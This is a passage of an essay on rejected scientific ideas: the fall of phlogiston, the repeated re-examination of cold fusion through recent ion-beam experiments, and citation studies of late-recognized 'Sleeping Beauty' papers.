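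A few chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, as textbooks often mention. According to Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, most chemists more sensibly accepted that the metal absorbed something from the air, but insisted that it also gave off phlogiston. That answer protected the theory but added a second process to every case of burning.

### How oxygen replaced it

Lavoisier began experimenting with burning in 1772. He found that phosphorus and sulphur also gained weight when they burned, and that the volume of air in the vessel shrank. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, notes that Lavoisier first tried to explain this without giving up phlogiston. He only gradually came to think that air alone could explain the results.

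The two sides then spent more than ten years explaining the same experiments differently. Much of the disagreement involved "inflammable air", now called hydrogen.

| Experiment | Explanation with phlogiston | Explanation with oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Priestley heats red mercury calx and collects a gas in which things burn very well (1774) | The calx takes phlogiston out of the air, leaving "dephlogisticated air" | The calx gives off oxygen and becomes mercury |
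| Henry Cavendish sets off a mixture of inflammable air and Priestley's gas with a spark and gets water (1781) | Both gases already contain water, which condenses out of them | Hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water |
| Priestley heats lead calx in inflammable air, and the gas disappears as lead forms (1783) | The calx absorbs the gas, which is phlogiston | Oxygen leaves the calx and combines with the hydrogen to form water |

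Priestley's experiment of 1783 seemed to support the phlogiston theory. He believed inflammable air was phlogiston and predicted that a calx would absorb it and turn into metal, which seemed to happen. Lavoisier replied that the experiment must have produced water, which Priestley hadn't noticed because he had trapped the gas over a basin of water. Priestley repeated it over mercury and found the water. He did an experiment that could undermine his own theory and accepted the result, so Rousseau's third trait doesn't apply to him here.

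But he didn't give up phlogiston. He adopted a new version from Cavendish, in which hydrogen was water with extra phlogiston and oxygen was water without it. When they combined, the phlogiston evened out and left ordinary water. Chang finds no contradictions in this theory. Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide by experiment between it and the oxygen theory, because adding oxygen to a substance amounted to removing its phlogiston and adding water.

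Lavoisier's great advantage was his balance. In a public demonstration in 1785, he passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings. The iron took up oxygen, hydrogen came out the other end, and he showed that the weights before and after matched. Kusch reports that Lavoisier claimed a pound of water contained 0.86866273 of a pound of oxygen. The modern figure is about 0.888, so only the first of his eight decimal places was right, and his critics had reason to doubt his precision. But the method was sound, and other chemists could use it on almost any reaction.

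In 1787 the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan published perhaps the most fully developed defence of phlogiston. Lavoisier's wife, Marie-Anne, translated it into French, and Lavoisier and his allies replied to it chapter by chapter. Kirwan abandoned phlogiston in 1791, saying he knew of no clear experiment showing that it combined with oxygen to form what is now called carbon dioxide, as his theory required. Priestley accepted in 1796 that metals combine with oxygen, but he defended phlogiston until he died in 1804.

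Labinger and Weininger think oxygen won because Lavoisier's side could predict new results while their opponents could only explain results they already knew. Chang disputes this. Lavoisier had expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid rather than water, and he worked out what water was made of only after hearing about Cavendish's result. He later got hydrogen from iron and water, but that result also followed from Cavendish's theory.

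Chang seems to be right that no single experiment decided the matter. Chemists could reconcile the phlogiston theory with any one result by adjusting it, but the adjustments piled up and different chemists made different ones, while Lavoisier's followers could account for the weights in the same way each time. That is a good reason to prefer Lavoisier's theory, but it takes time to become persuasive, and reasonable people may be persuaded at different times.

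### Whether chemists gave up too early

Chang goes further and argues that chemists should have kept phlogiston alongside oxygen. He made this case most fully in his 2012 book *Is Water H2O?*, the main target of Kusch's paper.

Lavoisier also made mistakes. He thought that oxygen was the essential ingredient of acids, and its name means "acid-former". In 1810 Humphry Davy showed that muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, contains no oxygen. Lavoisier also believed that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, which came out of oxygen gas when things burned. Gunpowder was hard to explain this way because it burns without any gas around it, using oxygen locked up in a solid. Caloric was just as unobservable as phlogiston, and chemists eventually abandoned it too.

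Chang thinks the phlogiston and oxygen theories were both partly successful and wrong by modern standards, so there was no good reason to keep only one. In Kusch's summary of the argument, Chang thinks that scientists would have understood energy sooner if the phlogiston theory had survived. Burning does release energy stored in the fuel, which the oxygen theory explained badly. Chang also suggests that chemists who thought of phlogiston as a weightless fluid might have discovered the electron sooner, since several of them had linked phlogiston with electricity.

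Kusch replies that there was no single phlogiston theory to keep. Stahl, the French chemists and the British chemists meant different things by the word. Cavendish and Kirwan at times identified phlogiston with hydrogen, a gas they could weigh, so theirs was not the weightless fluid that might have led to the electron. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the links between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Kusch also thinks chemists could reasonably change sides because they had grounds to trust other chemists, since nobody could repeat every experiment.

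Chang and Kusch also disagree about how complete Lavoisier's victory was. Chang lists 24 people who resisted or doubted Lavoisier's system, including Cavendish, the engineer James Watt and the young Davy. Kusch points out that three of them had died by 1786, before Lavoisier published his textbook in 1789. He also cites the historian Carleton Perrin's counts for France, where 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, another 24 did so in the 1790s and only six held out. These counts are better evidence than a list of names, because they include the people who changed their minds. But Lavoisier had the most influence in France, and many of Chang's doubters were British or German.

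Kusch's argument about the electron is stronger than Chang's. To show that chemists gave up phlogiston too early, Chang would need a discovery that they missed because they had dropped it, and his example depends on a version of the theory that its best-known defenders didn't hold. His case is stronger as a claim about what was reasonable at the time. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, takes a middle position, arguing that chemists were rational to drop phlogiston and would also have been rational to keep it.

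Chemists did give phlogiston another chance. After Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, Johann Ritter in Germany argued that water was an element after all, and that electricity turned it into hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other. This was very close to Cavendish's theory, with negative electricity in place of phlogiston. Davy considered several systems of chemistry that included phlogiston, and until at least 1810 some people hoped, and others feared, that he would bring it back. By the definition used here, this was a small revival, but it did not lead to vindication.

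Chang himself convincingly explains why phlogiston stayed dead. If it had lost only because of Lavoisier's campaign against it, it should have recovered after the revolutionary government executed him in 1794, or after his theories of acids and heat collapsed, but it never did. By then chemists were treating all substances as combinations of parts with definite weights. That approach didn't depend on Lavoisier's mistakes, and it had no place for a principle that carried properties from one substance to another.

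### A decisive test or a better theory

Blondlot, Derjaguin, Priestley and Cavendish were all insiders. Phlogiston was even the accepted view, and Lavoisier was the dissenter. These failures therefore can't show whether outsiders are wrong more or less often than insiders. An outsider with a mistaken theory seldom persuades a hundred people to write about it or a famous physicist to cross the Atlantic to test it, so the failures historians remember come mostly from people with good positions.

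The three ideas also failed for different reasons. N-rays and polywater failed when critics showed that there was nothing new to explain. Physicists attributed the changes in brightness to the observers' eyes, and chemists attributed the infrared spectrum to impurities. Phlogiston failed because Lavoisier and other chemists found a better explanation for burning, a real process that any theory of chemistry still had to explain.

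A test can look decisive and still mislead people, as Eddy Palmer's search for stomach bacteria did. But Palmer had only failed to find the bacteria, while Wood and Rousseau also explained why other people thought they had found N-rays and polywater. To revive N-rays, someone would need new evidence that the rays exist and an explanation of why observers still reported seeing the beams after Wood removed the prism.

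A theory that was replaced by a better one can more easily be revived, because scientists judged only which explanation was doing better at the time, and the winner may later run into problems. Atomic theory came back after most eighteenth-century chemists had abandoned it, and neural networks came back after losing ground to rival methods in the 1990s. People remember those two because they returned, so they show only that revival is possible. Phlogiston could have returned when parts of Lavoisier's system proved wrong, but chemists repaired the system instead.

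Parts of a replaced theory can also reappear under another name. Chemists now say that a metal loses electrons when it rusts, which sounds a little like Stahl's claim that it loses phlogiston. A generous judge might call that a partial vindication. But the electrons go to the oxygen, which stays in the rust and accounts for the extra weight. Stahl's central claim, that burning and rusting release an ingredient called phlogiston, is therefore still false.

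## What repeated tests of cold fusion found

Few rejected ideas have been re-examined as often as cold fusion. The US Department of Energy reviewed it in 1989 and again in 2004, Google paid about 30 researchers to re-examine it from 2015, and the US government funded eight more projects in 2023. Most famous revivals of rejected ideas are famous because they succeeded. The work on cold fusion lets people see what specialists found when they returned to a rejected idea that isn't already known to be right.

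### The claim and what it implied

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, and the current drove deuterium into a palladium electrode. They reported that the apparatus gave off more heat than the electricity and any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

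Nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they normally fuse only if they collide at very high speed, as they do in stars. Deuterium atoms in a metal at room temperature move far too slowly for this, so by ordinary theory they should almost never fuse.

Fusion also leaves detectable products. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron and a light form of helium about half the time, and a proton and tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) the other half. Each fusion releases a known amount of energy, so a cell that made one watt of heat this way would emit about 900 billion neutrons a second. Anyone standing next to it could receive a fatal dose within an hour. Pons and Fleischmann reported far fewer neutrons than their heat required, and suggested that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. To believe this, physicists had to accept both that fusion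 happened at room temperature and that it mostly happened without its usual products.

### Why most laboratories gave up within months

Laboratories around the world tried the experiment, and most found nothing. On 1 May the physicist Steven Koonin and the chemist Nathan Lewis, both from Caltech, attacked the claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Lewis argued that hot spots in the cell could distort the temperature readings, that the palladium might store energy chemically and release it later, and that Pons and Fleischmann had done too few control experiments. An obvious control was to run the same cell with ordinary water. Pons and Fleischmann had also made a mistake in the gamma-ray spectrum they offered as evidence of nuclear reactions. A year after the press conference John Maddox, the editor who had taken a team to Benveniste's laboratory, published an editorial in Nature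 headed "Farewell (not fond) to cold fusion".

In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) give the most thorough recent criticism of this verdict. They object that the early failures weren't really replications, because Pons and Fleischmann hadn't published enough detail for anyone to copy their experiment. The pair's short paper of April 1989 omitted or was vague about how they prepared the palladium, loaded it with deuterium and calibrated their instruments. Peter Hagelstein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adds that Pons and Fleischmann said they found excess heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, while MIT's well-known failed attempt tested just one.

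If the effect was real and appeared in 10–20% of electrodes at random, a laboratory that tested one electrode would find nothing 80–90% of the time. It would need to test 14 to 29 electrodes for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. One laboratory's failure was therefore weak evidence against the claim. Failures from many laboratories were much stronger evidence, unless all the laboratories had missed the same unknown ingredient.

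But if nobody had the full method, the laboratories that did report heat weren't replicating the experiment either. Michael McKubre, a leading cold fusion researcher, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one exact replication, by a team of engineers who reported their results in 1996. They found up to 5% extra heat below 70°C, about 10% between 70°C and 99°C, and up to 150% at the boiling point. The largest figure is also the easiest to get wrong, because a boiling cell can throw out droplets as well as steam, and anyone who assumes that all the lost water evaporated will overestimate the heat.

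### The Department of Energy's two reviews

In April 1989 the US Secretary of Energy asked for a review of cold fusion, citing the potential benefits of fusion power. The review panel visited several laboratories, read published and unpublished reports, took part in a workshop and held five public meetings, but did not run its own experiments. In November it concluded that the reports of excess heat gave no convincing evidence that cold fusion would become a useful source of energy. It added that fusion at room temperature would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in the previous half century.

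The panel recommended against special funding or new research centres, but it was sympathetic to "modest support" for carefully focused experiments within existing budgets. It said researchers should, for example, exchange materials between laboratories and measure heat in sealed cells by more than one method.

The final report would have been harsher without Norman Ramsey, one of the panel's two chairs, who had just won a Nobel Prize in physics. He threatened to resign unless the panel added his preamble, in which he wrote that even a single short but valid period of cold fusion would be revolutionary, and that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved. The other chair, John Huizenga, suspected that Ramsey was deferring to Julian Schwinger and Willis Lamb, two Nobel laureates who had proposed theories of how cold fusion might work. Huizenga later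 wrote a book in which he called the affair the scientific fiasco of the century.

Ramsey also explained in his preamble why the dispute was so hard to settle. Even the strongest supporters said the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any good experiment that failed to find it. This problem, which persisted, is close to the experimenter's regress that Collins described.

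In 2004 the department carried out a second review at the request of researchers in the field. Hagelstein, McKubre and others wrote a summary of their best evidence. Eighteen reviewers from several disciplines assessed it, and nine of them also attended a one-day meeting. Their opinions were more divided than cold fusion's reputation would suggest:

| Question | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|
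| Do the experiments produce excess heat? | They split about evenly. Opinions ranged from finding the evidence compelling to finding none of it convincing |
| Do nuclear reactions occur in metals at these low energies? | Two-thirds of those who commented did not find the evidence conclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced |
| Should agencies consider individual, well-designed proposals? | Nearly all said yes |

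If all eighteen reviewers commented on the second question, twelve were unpersuaded, five were somewhat convinced and one was convinced. More reviewers accepted the heat than accepted a nuclear explanation for it, which is reasonable because unexplained heat might come from a measuring error or unfamiliar chemistry. Most reviewers, including some who accepted the heat, also complained that researchers couldn't repeat the effect reliably and hadn't made it any larger in more than ten years.

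McKubre later said that the nine reviewers who attended the meeting were almost uniformly positive. He may have meant that they favoured more research. At most six of all eighteen reviewers were even somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place, so that can't have been true of nearly all nine.

### Google's programme

In 2015 Google brought together a group that grew to about 30 scientists at the University of British Columbia (UBC), MIT, the University of Maryland and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Curtis Berlinguette, a UBC chemist who led the writing of the group's report, recalls in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that the group wanted to find out whether scientists had dismissed cold fusion too early. Its members agreed to work quietly for several years and to publish only after criticising each other's results.

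The group ran about twelve projects. Some researchers tried to pack as much deuterium or hydrogen as possible into palladium, others heated metal powders in hydrogen and measured the heat, and others bombarded metals with deuterium ions. In 2019 they reported in Nature that they had found no evidence of the effects supporters claimed.

Supporters of cold fusion had argued since the early 1990s that excess heat appeared only when the palladium held at least 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, which is difficult to achieve. The Google group found it hard to create the conditions in which cold fusion supposedly occurs, and concluded that nobody had yet credibly done so. They did not say they had ruled cold fusion out. They thought continued scepticism was justified but the original dismissal was perhaps premature.

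Messinger and colleagues complain that Google's teams repeated the mistake of 1989 by calling their work replication when the original method was still unknown. But after thirty years, that complaint also weakens the case for cold fusion, because supporters who had mastered the effect could have shown someone else how to produce it. In 2021 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, still found no widely accepted cold fusion experiment that worked on demand, although it thought there was a large body of evidence for the effect.

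The Google result was useful evidence because the researchers were open to finding cold fusion and had the money to look for it. Their failure to find it should lower anyone's estimate of the probability that cold fusion is real, but by less than if they had reached all the conditions that supporters specify.

### Firing deuterium into palladium

Berlinguette continued his research at UBC, but now tested whether electrochemistry could increase the rate of fusion already happening. His team published the results in Nature in August 2025, and news reports soon connected them with cold fusion.

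Physicists have known since 1934 that firing deuterium ions at a solid target containing deuterium can cause fusion. The UBC team built a bench-top machine that did this with a palladium target 0.3 millimetres thick. On one side of the target, 30,000 volts accelerated deuterium ions into the metal. The other side formed part of an electrochemical cell filled with heavy water, much like the one in the 1989 experiment.

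The researchers switched on the ion beam first. As deuterium built up in the palladium, incoming ions hit it more often, so the number of neutrons rose until it levelled off. They then switched on the electrochemical cell, which added deuterium from the other side. According to the supplement to Chen, Maiwald and colleagues (2025), *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*, the neutron rate rose by 15%, 11% and 18% in three targets, an average of about 15%.

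Fusion probably increased because the ions had more deuterium to hit. In UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025), Berlinguette compares the process to squeezing fuel into a sponge and says that one volt did what would normally take 800 atmospheres of pressure. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, the team filled the cell with ordinary water and the neutron rate fell by 88%, presumably because ordinary hydrogen replaced deuterium in the metal. Of the three main targets, the one most contaminated by ordinary hydrogen showed the smallest gain.

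The neutrons had the energy that physicists expect from deuterium fusion, and the detector counted several hundred times more of them than with the machine off, so the evidence that fusion took place is strong. But the machine used 15 watts to accelerate the ions and released about 6 billionths of a watt from fusion, so it consumed more than two billion times as much energy as it produced. Chen and colleagues write that loading the palladium gave a "net energy gain", which could mislead a casual reader. They mean that the ratio of energy out to energy in rose from about 4.1 to 4.5 parts in ten billion.

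None of this confirms what Pons and Fleischmann claimed. They had no ion beam, so their deuterium had to fuse without anything accelerating it. When the UBC team turned off the accelerating voltage for five minutes at a time, the neutron count fell to the background level, although the palladium was still full of deuterium. The count rose again as soon as they turned the voltage back on. The team didn't measure heat, and could hardly have detected the few billionths of a watt that the fusions produced. To produce one watt, the machine would have needed about 160 million times as many fusions.

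Outside scientists praised what the experiment showed. In Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), Jennifer Dionne of Stanford University said the result was either completely obvious or completely counter-intuitive, depending on how one looked at it. She thought the team had proved that an electric current could increase the amount of deuterium in the metal and so raise the fusion rate.

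### Results from the ARPA-E programme

In 2022, ARPA-E tried to end the stalemate with a call for proposals, *Exploratory Topics*, which offered about $10 million for projects lasting at most 30 months. When the U.S. Department of Energy announced the eight winners in 2023, ARPA-E's director, Evelyn Wang, said they would try to find out whether the area showed promise or "conclusively show that it does not".

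The agency preferred experiments that looked for neutrons and other radiation, because small errors in measuring heat had caused much of the earlier argument. Some teams still measured heat, and one project described by ARPA-E (2025) planned to combine radiation detectors with an instrument that could register a millionth of a watt. Texas Tech University received $1.15 million to analyse materials and help the other teams detect nuclear products.

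The programme's most striking published result so far comes from a team at the University of California, Davis, and Berkeley. In *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026) combined an ion beam with electrochemical loading, as the UBC team had, but used much slower ions. Collisions in their slowest beam had about a sixtieth of the energy of those at UBC. They tested titanium as well as palladium.

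Slower ions should be far less likely to fuse, and the fusion rate did fall as the researchers reduced the energy of the beam, but below a certain energy it levelled off. At the lowest energy they counted more than a billion billion times as many fusions as theory predicts for bare nuclei. The actual rate was still minute, because the predicted number is so close to zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025) put the rate many orders of magnitude below what energy production would require.

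Electrons in a metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's charge, which makes fusion easier. Physicists already knew about this effect, but their usual model can't explain why the rate levelled off. Karahadian and colleagues suggest that slow ions stop very near the surface, where the beam has damaged the metal and deuterium may collect. They also consider an unknown nuclear resonance.

Someone else needs to repeat the experiment, since a small background signal could also look like a rate that stops falling. The team had reason to think this wasn't the explanation, because it had measured the background for more than 350 hours and found it stable. But at the lowest energies the result depends on counting protons, since the neutron measurements provided an independent check only at higher energies.

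One of their controls was closer to the 1989 experiment. With the electrochemical cell running and the beam off, the detectors recorded no protons or neutrons above background. This didn't replicate Pons and Fleischmann's experiment either, and nobody was measuring heat. But it gives no support to the idea that loading palladium with deuterium is enough to make the deuterium fuse.

| | Pons and Fleischmann | Chen and colleagues | Karahadian and colleagues |
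|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1989 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Ion beam | None | Yes | Yes, much slower |
| Main evidence | Heat | Neutrons | Protons, with neutrons at higher energies |
| Energy released | Usable amounts, they claimed | Billionths of a watt | Far too little to use |
| Result without a beam | Excess heat, they claimed | No neutrons above background | No protons or neutrons above background |

As of October 2026, the 2025 and 2026 experiments seem to have no independent replications or detailed published critiques. Thomas Schenkel of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an author of both papers, so the second isn't an independent check of the first. ARPA-E doesn't appear to have published a final report on its programme. In August 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026) offered to license a related method, in which particles from a radioactive source trigger fusion in a loaded metal, but this isn't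 evidence that others have tested it.

Companies have not settled the question either, though a boiler that customers could buy and test would be strong evidence. Clean Planet, a Japanese firm founded in 2012, agreed in 2021 to develop industrial boilers that would run on heat from reactions between metals and hydrogen. A Japanese business publication reported at the time that the boilers would be on the market in 2023. Messinger and colleagues, who think well of the company, wrote in 2026 as if no one, including Clean Planet, had yet released a working reactor.

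### Whether scientists shut the field out too quickly

Messinger and colleagues argue that specialists judged cold fusion too quickly, misused the idea of replication and then made their verdict hard to challenge. David Lindley, an editor at Nature, wondered in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. Ridicule could damage the career of anyone who re-examined it. It also made the remaining research worse. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein wrote in 1994 that cold fusion researchers felt besieged and avoided criticising each other, so crackpots flourished among them.

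The three authors are not neutral. Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler belong to an MIT team in the ARPA-E programme, and both received some support for the paper from the Anthropocene Institute. They declare no relevant financial interests, and all three call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased. Their involvement doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check which episodes they chose. For example, they emphasise the physicist Rob Duncan, who spent two days examining the experiments and measurements at an Israeli laboratory for the television programme 60 Minutes in 2009 and came away convinced that the excess heat was real. Robert Wood's visit to Nancy was more informative because he secretly changed the apparatus and saw that the results stayed the same.

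They also say little about the money cold fusion did receive. The field was short of money and respect for many years, but some researchers were well funded. The state of Utah put $5 million into a National Cold Fusion Institute, which closed in 1991. Toyota paid for a laboratory in France, where Pons and Fleischmann continued their work, and closed it in 1998. Neither produced an experiment that other laboratories could reliably repeat.

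### The cost of a wrong rejection

Their most interesting argument comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists should consider the consequences of their errors when they decide how much evidence to demand. Emergency doctors keep many people with chest pain for tests, although most are not having a heart attack, because a patient who is having one could die if sent home. Courts demand strong evidence to avoid convicting innocent people, even though this lets some guilty people go.

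Huw Price, a philosopher and one of the three authors, applies this to rejected ideas under the slogan "Big Bang, Low Bar". If cold fusion worked, it might provide cheap and clean energy. Wrongly dismissing it could therefore do far more harm than running a few unnecessary experiments, so scientists should keep studying it even if the evidence is weaker than they would normally want. Messinger and colleagues think the 1989 panel should have looked for convincing evidence that there was nothing to find, rather than convincing evidence that the effect was real.

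Suppose a $10 million programme would reveal whether cold fusion worked, and a working version would be worth $1 trillion. The programme would be worth its cost if the chance of success was better than 1 in 100,000, so someone could sensibly fund it while being almost certain that cold fusion was false.

Anyone can promise a trillion dollars. Inventors of perpetual motion machines do, and Rousseau and Porto once wondered whether polywater might prolong life. If a large promise were enough to justify funding a claim on weaker evidence, the most extravagant claims would be the easiest to fund. Suppose 10,000 different claims each promised $1 trillion and only one in a million such claims was true. On average each would be worth $1 million, and testing them all at $10 million apiece would waste most of $100 billion. Whether a large promise justifies a test therefore depends on the base rate,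 which can't be inferred from the size of the promise. Funders also have to ask what the same money could do for solar power, batteries or ordinary fusion research.

Supporters of cold fusion can answer that they had more than a promise, since a distinguished electrochemist had reported the effect, trained scientists in several countries said they had seen it, and two Nobel laureates thought it worth theorising about. These were fair reasons to consider cold fusion much more plausible than perpetual motion in 1989. They weakened as the years passed without a repeatable experiment, though the even split over excess heat in 2004 suggests that they hadn't disappeared.

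The value of cheap energy can justify an experiment, but it doesn't make cold fusion any more likely to be real. Similarly, a doctor may order a test because a heart attack would be so dangerous, but the danger doesn't make it more likely that the patient is having one. Price's argument is about what to investigate, so someone who accepts all of it can still think that cold fusion is almost certainly false.

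The weakest part of the case is the demand for convincing evidence that there is nothing to find. Such evidence is hard to provide for an effect that supposedly appears at random and under conditions nobody can fully specify, so scientists could never close the question under that rule. ARPA-E's approach was more practical because it limited the money and time in advance. The 1989 panel and the 2004 reviewers had both recommended something similar on a smaller scale. Their requirements for further study were fairly modest, but researchers complained that the grants didn't follow, and ridicule was probably part of the reason.

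### Revival without vindication

Fleischmann was an insider in electrochemistry, but he and Pons were outsiders to nuclear physics, whose specialists led the attack on their claim. The specialists were hasty, but they considered the claim before rejecting it.

Research on cold fusion has since revived. A core of supporters kept working on it even after the rapid fall in publications that Ackermann counted. From 2015, specialists at leading laboratories returned to it with funding from Google and later from the US government, and the European Union funded two related projects from 2020. Berlinguette writes that research on low-energy nuclear reactions, as the field now calls them, has been readmitted to mainstream science. He has an interest in saying so, but papers in Nature and Nature Communications support his claim.

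Cold fusion has not been vindicated. Specialists rejected its central claim that electrolysis of heavy water with a palladium electrode releases large amounts of heat from nuclear fusion. Google's teams found no evidence for such effects, and researchers in the newer experiments detected fusion only when they fired ions at the metal.

Messinger and colleagues think it highly probable that scientists dismissed "some interesting new science" along with cold fusion, and they regard the work on fusion in metals as the beginning of that science. They may be right that the stigma delayed this research. But the claim that a metal can change how often nuclei fuse is different from the claim that specialists rejected in 1989. Physicists were already using beam experiments to study how electrons shield nuclei, and a Japanese team reported a strong effect of this kind in a physics journal in 2002.

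Vindicating cold fusion would require an experiment that independent laboratories could repeat and that produced excess heat and matching amounts of nuclear products without an ion beam. If the heat came from an unknown nuclear process, as Pons and Fleischmann suggested, the products might not be neutrons, but the process would still have to leave something others could measure.

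## What citation records and rejected manuscripts show about late recognition

Cold fusion is a single idea, and researchers kept returning to it partly because it was famous. Citation databases cover millions of papers that nobody selected by whether they were eventually recognized. Scientists cite the earlier papers they relied on or argued with, and a database can count how often each paper is cited every year. Most papers that attract citations begin to do so within a few years. A *Sleeping Beauty paper* attracts few for years and then suddenly attracts many.

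The name "Sleeping Beauty" comes from *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004). Anthony van Raan's group at Leiden University in the Netherlands uses citations to evaluate research. Scientists sometimes told the group that their own work would go unnoticed for a while because it was ahead of its time. Van Raan called this the "Mendel syndrome" and wanted to know how often such a claim could be true.

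### The beauty coefficient

Early studies used fixed cut-offs to find Sleeping Beauties, such as ten years with hardly any citations. To avoid such choices, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, gave each paper a score called the beauty coefficient, or B. It compares the paper's yearly citations with a straight line from the number in the year of publication to the number in the year it was cited most. A paper scores highly if its citations stay far below the line for a long time and then jump up to it.

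If c(t) is the number of citations a paper receives at age t, and its best year comes at age m, the height of the line at age t is:

L(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t / m

B is the sum of the yearly gaps between the line and the citations, each divided by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none):

B = sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of [L(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

Suppose a paper receives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 citations in its first five years, and never does better than 9.

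| Age of paper | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Height of the line | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Gap | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Gap divided by citations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

B is the sum of the bottom row, which is 12. The division makes early citations count heavily against a paper. With 2 citations in each of the first four years instead of 1, B would be 5.25. A paper scores 0 if its citations rise steadily or peak in the year it appears.

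A high score doesn't show how long recognition took, because B depends on both the delay and the height of the citation peak. A paper first cited 11 years after publication, with 100 citations that year, scores 500, as does a paper first cited after 101 years, with 10 citations that year. Ke and colleagues therefore calculate the year of awakening separately, as the year when citations are furthest below the line.

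### Late recognition in 22 million papers

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers published between 1900 and 2011 in the Web of Science, a database that covers most fields. The scores ranged continuously from about −12 to 11,600, so there was no natural boundary between ordinary papers and Sleeping Beauties. The team concluded that Sleeping Beauties are "far from exceptional".

That phrase could mislead people, because delays can come in every size and large ones can still be rare, as with earthquakes. In the Web of Science, a score of about 33 was enough to put a paper in the top 1%. A paper with no citations for seven years and 12 in the eighth would score 36, so about 99% of the papers had a milder delay.

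But of the 15 papers with the highest scores, 12 took more than 50 years to awaken. The top-scoring paper, published in 1906 by the German chemist Herbert Freundlich, is about how dissolved substances stick to solids. It awoke in 2002. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, which introduced the method now called principal component analysis, took 101 years. The method reduces many measurements to a few and is much easier to use with a computer.

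Burrell (2005) pointed out in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that if citations arrive at random, some papers will seem to awaken by chance. Ke and colleagues tested a version of this idea by shuffling the citations among physics papers, keeping the number each paper received and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest score in the shuffled data was 30, but one real paper scored 1,722. Chance could explain many mild cases, but probably not the famous ones.

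Most of the top papers seem to have gained recognition because researchers in another field found a use for them. Ke and colleagues found that about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For example, William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958, and its citations began to rise sharply in 2007, when many laboratories wanted the material to make graphene. Wayne Zachary's 1977 paper about friendships in a small group received little attention for about 30 years, until researchers developing ways to find clusters in networks began using his data as a standard test.

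The top 15 consists largely of methods, formulas and measurements that chemists, physicists and statisticians had little reason to dispute when they appeared, so nobody had to admit a mistake before citing Hummers or Zachary. Several of the authors were eminent, including Pearson, Albert Einstein and Irving Langmuir, the chemist who later lectured on pathological science. The list is good evidence that useful work can go unnoticed for a lifetime, but it is little help in estimating how often specialists wrongly reject a claim.

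### The chance of awakening after a long sleep

In a 2004 study, van Raan measured how much the chance of recognition falls as the years pass, which is closer to what a neglected scientist would want to know. He searched a database of about 20 million papers published since 1980. He defined a paper as in "deep sleep" if it averaged no more than one citation a year. He looked at sleeps of five to ten years and then counted the citations over the next four.

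Of about a million papers published in 1988, 48 were rarely cited for ten years, a period van Raan calls a "deep sleep", and then received more than 20 citations in the next four years. Only one of them received more than 50. Across all his data, van Raan found that the number of awakenings was roughly proportional to 1/s^2.7, where s is the length of the sleep in years, so about 15% as many papers awaken after ten years as after five. The number fell less steeply with the length of the sleep for papers that received between one and two citations a year during it.

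The most extreme case van Raan found was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that later became important in string theory. Excluding self-citations, the paper received no citations for ten years, then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski had rediscovered the same phenomenon, and a colleague who remembered Romans's paper told him about it. Like Waterston's work on gases, the paper got its credit after someone else had found the idea independently.

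van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, repeated the exercise with about 7.2 million medical papers. They found 5,247 that had at most one citation a year for five years and then at least five a year for the next five. Another 4.28 million had the same slow start and never reached the second threshold in the time allowed. By this measure, about one slow-starting medical paper in 800 awoke, which van Raan and Winnink round to one in a thousand.

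Longer sleeps again produced fewer awakenings. Among medical papers published from 1998 to 2002, 1,568 awoke after five years but only 194 did so after ten. The decline is less clear beyond that. For papers published from 1980 to 1984, the numbers were:

| Length of sleep | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that awoke | 291 | 75 | 49 | 26 | 35 |

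The small rise at 25 years may be an accident, since the numbers are low and the method can count one paper under more than one sleep length. Medical research also grew by about 3% a year, so a paper that awoke later had more new papers that might cite it and could reach five citations a year more easily. Van Raan and Winnink used only sleeps of 5, 10 and 15 years to estimate how quickly the numbers fall.

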